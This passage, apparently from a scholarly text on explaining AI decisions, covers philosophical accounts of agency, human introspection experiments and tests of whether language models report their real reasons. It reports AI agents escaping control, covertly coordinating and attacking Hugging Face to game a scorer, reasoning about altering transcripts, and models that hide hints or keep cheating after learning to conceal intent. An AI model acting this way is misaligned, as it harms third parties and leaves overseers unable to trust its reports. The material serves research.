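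The insurer's program that refuses claims has the role of an agent, but it is probably not even a thin agent. Nothing in it represents how claims ought to turn out, and if a letter came back undelivered, it would not try another address. The goal it serves is the insurer's, so a system can have an agent's role in a workflow without having goals of its own that explain its behaviour.

### The intentional stance

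The best-known argument for explaining machines by beliefs and desires comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. People taking the physical stance use the laws of physics and what they know about the thing's composition, which works for everything in principle but is usually far too laborious. People taking the design stance assume that the thing works as its makers intended, so they can predict what a chainsaw will do from a diagram of it. People taking the intentional stance treat the thing as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires.

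In Dennett's view, an intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can predict usefully and at length by assuming that it has certain goals and knowledge. His favourite example was a chess computer. A player facing it may see that it has 20 or 30 legal moves. If she assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules, she can rank the moves from wise to foolish and expect it to make one of the best few, without knowing anything about the program.

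Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, uses this idea to defend explanation methods such as LIME. Critics object that the simple explanations these methods give are neither complete nor faithful to the network's calculation. Zerilli replies that nobody demands such complete and faithful explanations from a judge, who can explain a lenient sentence by saying that she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to help him reform. Others can assess her explanation without an account of her neurons, although her brain is at least as hard to follow as a neural network. Zerilli therefore argues that in many cases people can judge whether an automated decision is justified from an explanation that has roughly the form of beliefs and desires and tracks what the system does. He allows that other cases call for a deeper explanation.

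*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the comparison with judges. It denies that people and AI systems are equally opaque, partly because people who state a reason often hold themselves to it afterwards. But even if the comparison is fair, the intentional stance is not much use for understanding a classifier. Someone who took it towards the pneumonia model would assume that the model wants to identify patients in danger and knows about lungs, and would wrongly expect it to give asthma patients a high risk. The stance works by assuming that a system will do the sensible thing, so it fails when the system does not, which is when doctors most need a warning.

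The pneumonia team discovered by reading a rule that the model treated asthma as protecting people from pneumonia. Zerilli could say that the model falsely believes this. That description fits the model's behaviour, and a doctor who heard it would see the danger at once. It is a convenient way to report the discovery, but it would not have helped anyone make it.

Several different beliefs can also predict a classifier's behaviour equally well. In the earlier blood test example, a model that relied on the doctor's order and one that relied on the illness behaved identically at the training hospital. An observer could attribute either belief to either model and make no wrong predictions until another hospital started using the model. The usefulness of explaining a classifier therefore depends almost entirely on how well the explanation continues to predict its behaviour in new cases, and phrasing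 the explanation in terms of beliefs and desires adds little.

### What a responsible overseer needs

Baum and colleagues (2022), in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a conclusion similar to Zerilli's through an argument about responsibility. They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a job. If Herbert rejects April because of her race, she can blame him. But if an automated system ranks her last and excludes her, perhaps also because of her race, no person made that decision, and the people who built and bought the system may have been unable to foresee this ranking. April would then be in much the same moral position as someone harmed by a natural disaster, which seems wrong when so many people were involved in the system.

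Baum and colleagues therefore often want a person to make the final decision. But people are responsible only for decisions they understand well enough. Suppose Herbert thinks April is the best candidate and the system ranks her last. If he can't find out why, he can't tell whether the system has detected a false qualification or is penalising her for her race, and it would be harsh to blame him for guessing wrong. Baum and colleagues conclude that he needs an explanation, and that a reasons explanation suits him especially well.

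Herbert does need to know what lowered April's rank. If it was a two-year gap in her employment, he can ask her about it and decide for himself whether it is a reason to rank her lower. But he could also learn about the gap from a causal explanation, which could show that April would have come third without it. The argument shows that an overseer needs explanations in terms he can weigh, but it doesn't show whether the system has reasons of its own.

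### Whether explanation methods give reasons

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. Graff divides theories of reasons into two families and finds that neither fits the methods now used to explain opaque models.

Causal theories, such as Davidson's, explain an action by the agent's mental states or dispositions. Someone who acts for a reason also takes it to count in favour of the action, as a doctor takes a fever to count in favour of antibiotics. Graff sees no clear way for an opaque model's internal states to amount to this attitude. Interpretative theories hold that a reasons explanation presents a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's point of view. Anyone who offers such an explanation must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs, and must be ready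 to answer further questions, such as why the decision-maker cared about the reason given. According to Graff, opaque models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions. Causal explanations would describe the methods' results better, and talk of reasons could lead users to expect too much of a system and rely on it more than they should.

Davidson's account requires a desire as well as a belief, and the sepsis model has no desire. The nearest thing to one in a neural network is the loss, the number that training reduces, but the finished network does not compute the loss. It only turns a patient's record into a score. If a doctor asks why low blood pressure raised the score to 41, the answer will be about the records used in training, not about why the model cared whether the patient had sepsis, because it has no such concern.

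Other programs fit the theories much better, because programmers wrote goals into them. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents choose actions from a tree of goals and plans, with a condition attached to each option. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes one whose goal is to get coffee. It can use the office kitchen, where coffee is free but poor and requires a staff card. It can go to the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in, or buy good, expensive coffee from a shop. Suppose it picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. Its answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

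- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- its own card was there;
- a staff card was available;
- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Only two parts of the explanation are needed to answer why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's: its own card was there, and the agent preferred to use it.

These answers meet Davidson's test about as well as anything could, since the program selected the action by checking those very conditions. Here, a reasons explanation is also a mechanistic one. Yet the program has nothing more to say if someone asks what is so good about free coffee. It is a thin agent with excellent explanations. (They were less useful to people than one might expect. In Winikoff's experiment, explanations brought no clear benefit, and in some situations people did worse with a full explanation than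 with none.)

### A language model with a plan

A language-model agent falls between the classifier and the coffee program. Its goals come partly from training, where no one can read them, and partly from instructions and plans written in ordinary language. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to get a patient scanned by Friday. The agent writes a plan, finds no recent kidney test in the record, and orders one before it books the scan. According to the plan, the test is needed because the scan uses a dye that can harm weak kidneys.

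Anscombe's question applies naturally here. The agent ordered the test to find out about the kidneys, so that it could book a safe scan and meet the Friday deadline. Staff can check this explanation without trusting the plan. They could add a recent kidney result to a copy of the record, or change the request to a scan without dye, and see whether the agent still orders the test. If it skips the test in both cases, and looks for another appointment when its first choice is taken, then its representations and goal affect its behaviour as the explanation says.

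The written plan may also be one of the causes of the agent's behaviour, because the model reads it again before each step. A list of words from LIME does not affect the classifier's output. Staff could edit the plan and watch what changes, much as researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California. They would need separate tests to check whether the plan mentions everything that influenced the agent's behaviour.

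Graff's objections concerned explanations of classifications, and they have less force here. Avoiding kidney damage is a recognisable concern, and the agent can answer further questions about it, at least in words. Graff could still object that the agent may write "this could harm the patient" and act accordingly without taking the harm as a reason. But that is a doubt about thick agency, which staff don't need to resolve to learn why the agent ordered the test.

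### Sophisticated tools in the space of reasons

One account of thick agency comes from the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. Sellars held that to say someone knows something is to place her in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Brandom added that this space is social. *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?* (Heinrichs and Knell, 2021) illustrates this with a barbecue. Alice tells Bob that it will rain that afternoon. She is now committed to giving reasons if he asks, such as a satellite picture she saw on the forecast. Bob is entitled to use her claim in his own reasoning, so he can tell Carol to cancel the barbecue and refer her to Alice if she objects.

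Heinrichs and Knell argue that AI systems only seem to make claims of this kind, because the systems cannot undertake commitments, and that they are only "very sophisticated tools". People can still reason from their output, just as a dog's owner may conclude from its barking that a stranger is at the door. But if nobody is there, he cannot seriously hold the dog to account. The duty to give reasons falls on the user. A doctor who gives a patient a diagnosis has to justify it herself and can cite the AI system's output only as evidence, as she would cite what she heard through a stethoscope.

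Heinrichs and Knell go further and suggest that if nobody can check a system's output, it might be better not to count it as evidence at all. They mention statistical evidence from past uses only in brackets, but a doctor can cite that evidence as her reason for the diagnosis, just as she can cite trials as her reason for prescribing lithium. She can therefore meet her commitment to give reasons even though the system is opaque.

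The argument is clearly right about the sepsis model, which cannot withdraw a score when shown that it conflicts with another. It is harder to apply to the scanning agent. If a nurse points out that the patient had a kidney test at another hospital that morning, the agent may withdraw its claim that there was none, cancel its order and apologise. Heinrichs and Knell would say that it only appears to treat itself as bound. But they admit that nobody may know which capacity a system would need to be really bound, and they leave open whether future systems could have it. Brandom's own standard is more lenient, since he considers the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, quite suitable.

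A more practical difference is that a person's commitments last. If Alice is often wrong about the rain, Bob will stop listening to her, so she has a reason to be careful. An AI agent's run may end when it has booked the scan, and the next run may start with no record of the agent's earlier promises. Someone at the hospital would have to decide to give the agent a permanent memory and make sure that it kept those promises.

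### Whether optimisation rules out norms

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that language models trained in the usual way could never become thick agents. Sarma says an agent must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain can make up for crossing them (incommensurability). It must also be able to stop as soon as it detects that it is about to cross one, without first comparing the value of stopping with that of going on (apophatic responsiveness).

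Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings by giving each answer a single score, and training adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Each score has to combine accuracy, politeness and safety. Sarma concludes that such a system can only trade these off against one another, and that while it may produce words that look like a commitment to a norm, it has no way to keep to the norm when breaking it scores better.

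A single number is less limiting than this suggests. Suppose a system could gain at most G by crossing a boundary, and the penalty for crossing it is P. An action that is certain to cross the boundary is worth at most G − P, so if P is larger than G, the system will always prefer to do nothing. If the action has only a probability q of crossing it, the system may still go ahead when qP < G. With P set at 1,000 times G, it could accept risks below 0.1 per cent. People also accept small risks of doing serious wrong, for example whenever they drive. Sarma rejects an infinite penalty on the grounds that it is mathematically unstable and still a form of maximising. A finite penalty avoids the instability, but the second objection still applies, because refusing an action because it scores badly differs from seeing that it is forbidden.

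That complaint is about what happens inside the system, but most of the evidence for it is about training. A trained language model uses fixed weights to calculate which words are likely to come next, and it need not compare rewards. Natural selection also works on something like a single quantity, the number of surviving descendants, and it produced people who keep promises even when doing so is against their interests. Sarma holds that optimisation fully determines language models but not people. Establishing that contrast would require examining what trained models have learned, which researchers can so far do only in part.

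Sarma's example of a pilot is also poorly chosen. Sarma writes that an autopilot keeps optimising when its instruments contradict one another, while a human pilot senses that something is wrong and stops. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots then raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the Atlantic. Engineers can build a device that stops when it detects a conflict, but that would not make it a thick agent.

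Sarma could answer that the autopilot follows a rule, while norms also cover situations nobody wrote a rule for. This is the more plausible part of the argument, because an agent with broad abilities will meet many such situations. People can investigate how it behaves in them.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two outside research organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The most detailed account of the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research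 to OpenAI for six days. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, which an automated scorer would grade. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but some found a way to communicate. Many of those that did had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. According to METR, the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept cheating, and less to steal the answers.

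An incident rate leaves all this out, and it also depends on which agents are counted. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which is 58 per cent of the roughly 1,200 that communicated. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and if the total was 20,000, the rate would be 3.5 per cent. Among 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, the rate was over 90 per cent. None of these figures would help predict what the same agents would do if given other work.

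Knowing the motive helps engineers decide what to change. If METR is right, restricting access to the answers would not have prevented the attack, but removing the impossible tasks might have. Similar trouble may also arise wherever an automated scorer grades an agent on a task the agent cannot honestly complete. Engineers can test these predictions by running the agents again with solvable tasks.

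An explanation of what the agents did has to mention how they represented their situation. They had already worked out how to produce the answers the scorer required, but they believed it would also check how they had got them, and they spent much of their effort trying to get round this check. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented one. If so, the check cannot have caused the agents' behaviour, and only their false belief in it can explain that effort.

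Knowing an agent's motive also helps distinguish cases that look alike from outside. Some agents tried to hide the evidence of their cheating. If they wanted to deceive the people supervising them, OpenAI would have reason to distrust every record they left, including records of ordinary work. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering their transcripts wanted to fool the scorer, which is still alarming but a narrower problem.

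Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so they were not simply trying to raise their own scores. Many of these agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose, but METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". Someone who took the intentional stance and assumed that each agent wanted only its own success would have predicted much less cooperation.

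This evidence has limits. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also relied heavily on the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which may not be faithful. Those agents' behaviour offers some support, since their interest in Hugging Face fell when the attack turned up little about the scorer. But many of their runs had ended by then, which would have reduced activity anyway.

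Explaining most of METR's finding requires only thin agency. The agents represented a scorer, aimed to pass, and chose means to that end, as AlphaGo Zero does when it plays Go. The exception seems to be METR's report that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong pointed to one agent that had called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

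The agents' behaviour does not settle whether norms bind such systems. Sarma could cite the agents that joined in as proof that norms do not, but people also do things they know to be wrong. Someone who believes in thick AI agents could cite the one that refused, but a thin agent could have learned from its training to write about ethics, and sometimes to stop after doing so. For OpenAI, the useful fact is that the agents that joined in already had the relevant information, so telling them again that attacking other companies is wrong would probably not have been enough.

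METR's investigation did not cover how the agents acquired these motives during training. Knowing an agent's goal can help people avoid the situations that trigger the behaviour. To remove the tendency itself, OpenAI would need to know which part of the training produced it, and the agents' reasons do not show that.

### Who answers for an agent

Hugging Face was entitled to an answer from someone. The agents could give part of it by providing a record of what they were trying to do, but they could not pay for the damage or promise that it would never happen again. Some philosophers fear that this leaves a "responsibility gap", in which the system cannot be responsible because it is not a thick agent, and people cannot be responsible because they neither controlled nor foresaw its actions.

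The philosopher Sven Nyholm tries to close the gap by pointing out that current AI systems have only supervised agency. They pursue goals within rules while someone with authority can stop them or take over. Nyholm sees this as a form of acting together, so he looks for responsibility as one would in a team. Köhler accepts that the agency is supervised but denies that there is a team, because current systems lack the capacities that acting together requires. In his view, a supervised agent is still an instrument. People already use animals in this way, and the animal's agency does not excuse them. If a shepherd's dog bites a walker while herding, the shepherd cannot excuse himself by saying that the dog chose to bite, because he sent it into the field, could have called it back, and should have known its temper.

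This fits an agent that does its assigned task badly. The Hugging Face case is less simple, because nobody was using the agents to attack anyone. It is more like a dog that gets out and kills a neighbour's sheep. The owner did not use the dog to kill sheep, but he still has to answer for the broken fence because he kept the dog and was supposed to control it. What he could have foreseen also matters a good deal. METR notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If staff knew this at the time, it would be much harder to call the July events unforeseeable.

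OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so no other organisation shared the blame. Usually the developer and the operator are different organisations. A hospital that runs a scheduling agent decides what goal to give it, which records it can change and who monitors it. The company that trained the agent knows, or should know, how it behaves when it cannot reach a goal by permitted means. If the agent cancels an operation overnight, the hospital and the company can each blame the other.

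The agent's reasons can help to settle this. If the hospital had told it to cut overtime in the operating theatres, and it cancelled the last operation of the day to do so, the hospital has to explain why it set that goal without protecting urgent cases. But suppose the agent could not find a free bed and cancelled the operation to clear its list of unfinished tasks. The hospital had not asked for that, so the developer has to explain why its agent treats an empty list as success. Staff could test either explanation on copies of the records without deciding whether the agent is more than a tool.

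Baum and colleagues propose having a person make each decision, but that would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to act without asking. The hospital could still require approval for a few kinds of action, such as cancelling an operation. The manager who receives the request would need to see what the agent is trying to achieve by it. She would be in Herbert's position if she saw only that the operation scored 41 on a priority scale, whereas she could telephone the ward if the reason given was that there is no bed.

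## Self-explanation: whether people and language models report their real reasons

A manager who phones the ward about a bed assumes that a bed shortage was the agent's real reason for cancelling the operation. People make the same assumption about one another, and psychologists have found that it is often false. Some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to demand better explanations from AI systems than people can give.

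### The double standard objection

In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that nobody holds judges or loan officers to this standard. They can name a few considerations, but may not know everything that swayed them. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations of automated decisions, but think these need only be of the kind people give one another. In their view, how much explanation to demand depends on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

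Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the double standard argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to complain that opaque AI should be more transparent. The first premise rests largely on experiments in which people explained their own choices incorrectly.

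### Stockings and detergent

In one of the experiments described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, possibly because shoppers put off choosing until they have seen everything. Nobody gave the position as a reason. When interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

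In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the share of students who gave the related answer (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide.

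People also named causes that had made no difference. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall, and 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched without the noise.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by applying a theory about what usually influences such judgements, not by observing how they reached them. Their explanation is correct if the theory happens to fit. For example, students read an extract from a novel and reported that a description of a messy crib had increased its emotional impact, although it had not. Other students, who had read the extract without the description, predicted almost the same effect, so the readers' reports contained little that an outsider could not have guessed.

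Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, but add that their own guesses about what would influence people were mostly wrong too. A recent reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that critics of introspection misread the stocking study because they test whether people know the causes of a decision process, not whether they know the process itself. A shopper may be right that she compared the pairs and found the last one finest, without knowing that its position made it seem finer. This may answer the criticism of introspection, but a rejected job applicant usually wants to know the causes. If his accent made his answers sound weaker, an interviewer could sincerely report that his answers were weak without telling him that his accent had affected how they were judged.

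### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to separate people's choices from their explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

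Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at once, or 13 per cent, and no more than 26 per cent including those they mentioned only afterwards. When they didn't notice a swap, they explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some explanations referred to features that only the swapped-in face had. A few described the face the participant had actually chosen. For example, one participant mentioned a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

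Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results with jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. The detection rate depends a good deal on the materials. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants noticed 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 per cent of swaps between sad ones.

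In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants notice the swap but hesitate to say so. They ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen when someone is surprised. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant mentioned them, and some participants later acknowledged swaps they had not reported. The evidence is less conclusive than Grassi and colleagues claim, because a pupil might react to a mismatch the person is unaware of, and one of the groups compared had only 11 people.

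Even if they are right, the explanations are no more truthful, because a participant who knows she is holding the wrong picture and still explains why she chose it gives a reason she knows to be false.

These experiments support the first premise for quick judgements of taste. They are weaker evidence about a doctor who recorded a patient's low blood pressure before ordering antibiotics, because she can consult her record and has a standard medical reason for the order. Recruiters and judges are probably in between, because they follow rules but also rely on impressions.

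### Reasons to ask more of AI

Hill disputes the second premise, which is open to doubt because finding that human decisions are opaque may be a reason to ask more of people as well. Some employers already do this by making interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score each answer separately.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard of transparency that is stricter for programs than for people. They start from a principle that Zerilli and colleagues share: important decisions should be as transparent as people can reasonably make them. Engineers can inspect a program's design far more easily than anyone can inspect a brain, so they can make programs more transparent. Engineers also choose the design and can change it, which makes them more responsible for what a program does than for what other people do.

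Someone could explain the Boeing 737 MAX crashes by saying that MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, "believed" the nose was too high. People explain one another's mistakes this way, but here it leaves out the design fault that made MCAS rely on a single sensor.

The example works well because programmers wrote MCAS by hand. Engineers can inspect the layers of a large neural network just as easily, but they learn much less about its decisions. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that some networks respond to combinations of inputs that don't correspond to any belief people could put into words, so explanations of these networks have to come from their design. But a diagram of the layers would not help a refused claimant either. Their principle is the strongest objection to an insurer that chose not to use a readable model that was just as accurate.

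Zerilli and colleagues also consider the objection that one algorithm can decide the fate of millions. They reply that a supreme court can too, and that both should then meet a high standard. This reply overlooks the value of a second opinion. Suppose one claims adjuster in twenty would refuse a particular honest claim because of a prejudice she is unaware of. If the insurer assigns two adjusters at random and pays unless both refuse, the chance of losing the claim through that prejudice is only 1 in 400. Variety among people therefore gives some protection against reasons nobody has detected, whereas a second run of the same model will normally repeat the first refusal.

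### Stated reasons as commitments

Peters, in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts the experiments but denies that they show people and AI systems to be equally opaque. Someone who states a reason also tells others what to expect. If Herbert, the personnel manager, says he rejected an applicant for lack of experience, and a week later hires someone with just as little, his colleagues will call him inconsistent. He therefore has a motive to apply the rule he stated. Even if lack of experience wasn't his real reason for the first decision, it may become his reason for later ones.

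Explanation tools do not make a system behave as they describe. If LIME reports that a classifier relied on a defendant's age when it actually relied on ethnicity, the classifier does not start using age as a result, and the report remains wrong until a programmer notices the error.

Some evidence suggests that people come to act on reasons they made up. Participants in a later choice-blindness experiment saw the same pairs of faces again and tended to choose the face they had wrongly defended. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, likewise report that earlier studies found people's preferences for swapped-in options increased. Peters also cites an experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, who misled people about their answers to policy questions. Many accepted the false answer as their own, and their attitudes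 were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

But people can also change their reasons to suit the decision. In experiments by Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), participants assessed applicants, some streetwise and others well educated, for jobs such as police chief. They tended to treat whichever quality a male applicant had as the important one. When participants had to commit to criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

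Stated reasons controlled decisions when people gave them in advance. A reason found afterwards can sound sensible for each applicant, and the inconsistency appears only when somebody compares applicants. Peters takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people usually keep to their reasons, but colleagues who never compare applicants would not notice it. Even if giving a reason commits someone to following it later, the first applicant has still received a false explanation. Peters claims only that human explanations are sometimes more transparent than those of AI systems, and the evidence supports that where other people check for consistency, as appeal courts do.

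### Planting a hint

Peters has in mind systems in which one program decides and a separate program explains. A language model does both with the same network and will explain any answer on request. Faithfulness is the degree to which such an explanation matches the process that produced the output.

The usual test of faithfulness resembles the card trick. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions it. An explanation that discusses only the merits of C leaves out something that probably changed the answer.

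Models sometimes change their answers by chance, so researchers have to correct for this when measuring how often explanations mention a hint. Suppose each question has four options. After the hint, the model switches to the hinted option in 30 per cent of cases and to each of the two remaining options in 3 per cent. About 3 in every 30 switches to the hinted option would then probably have happened anyway, so the hint caused about nine-tenths of them. If the explanation mentions the hint after 27 per cent of these switches, the corrected rate is 0.27/0.9, or 30 per cent.

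Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They told GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to reason step by step before answering. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer. Others began with worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). These hints lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that had followed a hint, and only one mentioned the hint.

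The researchers also gave the models vague stories about two people and asked which had done something wrong. When the researchers swapped the people's roles, the models sometimes chose the answer that fitted a stereotype in both versions, citing different details of the story each time. The participants who assessed police chiefs had done much the same.

Companies have since trained reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tested whether two of these models mentioned the hints they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. One kind of hint gave the answer along with a message that someone had obtained it through unauthorised access. Claude mentioned this hint 41 per cent of the time and R1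 19 per cent.

Unfaithful explanations were on average longer than faithful ones, so the models were not leaving hints out to save space. Training Claude further to answer correctly made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder set. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

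### What the hint tests miss

A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, because doing so takes almost no work. A rate of 25 per cent therefore does not mean that three-quarters of a model's written reasoning is false. In 2025, METR tried hints that a model could use only after some calculation, and the written reasoning almost always revealed them. METR later found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote openly in their transcripts about getting past the scorer, which fits this result. An attack takes many steps, and an agent that has to plan them in writing leaves more of a record than a model that follows a simple hint.

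Asking a model directly does not solve the problem. Walden (2026), in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, asked models about unusual content in the question and gave them permission to use it. They still denied relying on hints that their changed answers showed they had used. (Whether this is lying depends on whether the models had any access to the fact they denied.)

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result from a different test. They examined whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions, using 18 recent models and 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics. Depending on the model, the explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap between the observer's accuracy without them and perfect prediction. For example, closing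 a quarter of the gap would raise an observer's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent.

The model's own explanations were also more useful than other models' explanations of its answers, even when the other models were stronger. In this respect the models did better than Nisbett and Wilson's readers, since outsiders could guess what those readers would report. However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were badly misleading.

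The two kinds of result are compatible, because an explanation can name the considerations that usually determine a model's answers and still omit the professor's remark that determined a particular answer. A doctor may therefore learn something from a model's explanations about how it generally weighs a fever, but an auditor who suspects that the model is responding to patients' surnames should change the surnames and run it again.

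### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers have compared an explanation with the calculation behind it in at least one simple case. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked it to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. Features inside the model had worked on the sum by two routes at once:

- a rough route combined the approximate sizes of the numbers and put the sum near 92;
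- an exact route handled only the last digits, and found that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Later features combined the results to get 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

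A language model's explanation of how it adds can differ from its actual calculation because it learned the two in different ways. It learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the one, and it learned to add through training that adjusted its weights until its answers were right. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the calculation. Shoppers who say they chose stockings for the quality of the knit are likewise giving a reason that usually explains such choices.

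The difference would matter if the model made mistakes. If the rough estimate is wrong by less than 5, combining it with the last digit still gives the right answer. If it is wrong by between 5 and 15, the answer will be wrong by exactly 10, so a bad estimate could turn 95 into 85 or 105. Someone who believed the model's explanation would expect it to sometimes forget to carry the 1, which gives 85. They would not expect 105, or errors of 10 on 31 + 54, where there is nothing to carry.

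### Training a model to act as it explains

Peters's argument could partly apply to language models, because a reason a model writes down, like the scanning agent's plan, can influence what it does later in the same run. But if a company screens 1,000 applicants in a separate run each, the explanation from one run doesn't affect any other run.

Training can have a more lasting effect. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models when a second model could use their written reasoning to predict their answers to altered questions. When the alterations added or removed a hint, training made a monitor that read the reasoning 35 percentage points more accurate. With more general alterations, prediction improved by only 2 points. The method worked much better when the researchers already knew what kind of influence to look for,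 so it is less help in finding unexpected ones like the asthma rule.

This training also differs from what Peters describes, because a model could earn the reward by changing its words to fit its conduct, whereas Herbert changes his conduct to fit his words. Changing the words would be just as good for an auditor, but a developer who wants a model to keep to acceptable reasons also needs its conduct to change. OpenAI attempts something like this with deliberative alignment, which trains models to recall the company's written safety rules, reason from them and answer accordingly.

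Rewarding a model only for the reasons it states can teach it to hide its real ones. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, it learned not to write this and often continued to cheat. Herbert could respond the same way if his colleagues objected to what he said but never looked at whom he hired.

One practical reason to ask more of a model than of a manager like Herbert is that a model's explanations are easier to test. A company can have a model assess the same applicant thousands of times, changing one detail each time and leaving it no memory of earlier assessments. Nobody can do this with Herbert. The company can then check whether lack of experience leads to rejection as often as the explanations imply, and whether the applicant's accent or race makes a difference.

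### Uses of an unfaithful explanation

The model's account of how it added 36 and 59 misdescribes its mechanism, but it is a good justification of the answer. Anyone who doubts that the answer is 95 can follow the steps and confirm it, and a child could learn to add from them. Similarly, if a model suggests sepsis and cites a falling blood pressure and a positive blood culture, the doctor can check both. If she finds them, she has good reason to treat the patient, whatever made the model suggest sepsis.

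Checking the stated reasons works only if they are strong enough to support the conclusion by themselves. A blood culture can be enough to support a diagnosis, but "lack of relevant experience" is usually not enough to explain a rejection, since many applicants lack some experience and the employer hires a few of them anyway. An applicant may lack experience, and that may be an acceptable reason in general, even though something else, such as his surname, decided the matter. Checking his CV would confirm the explanation without revealing the influence of his surname.

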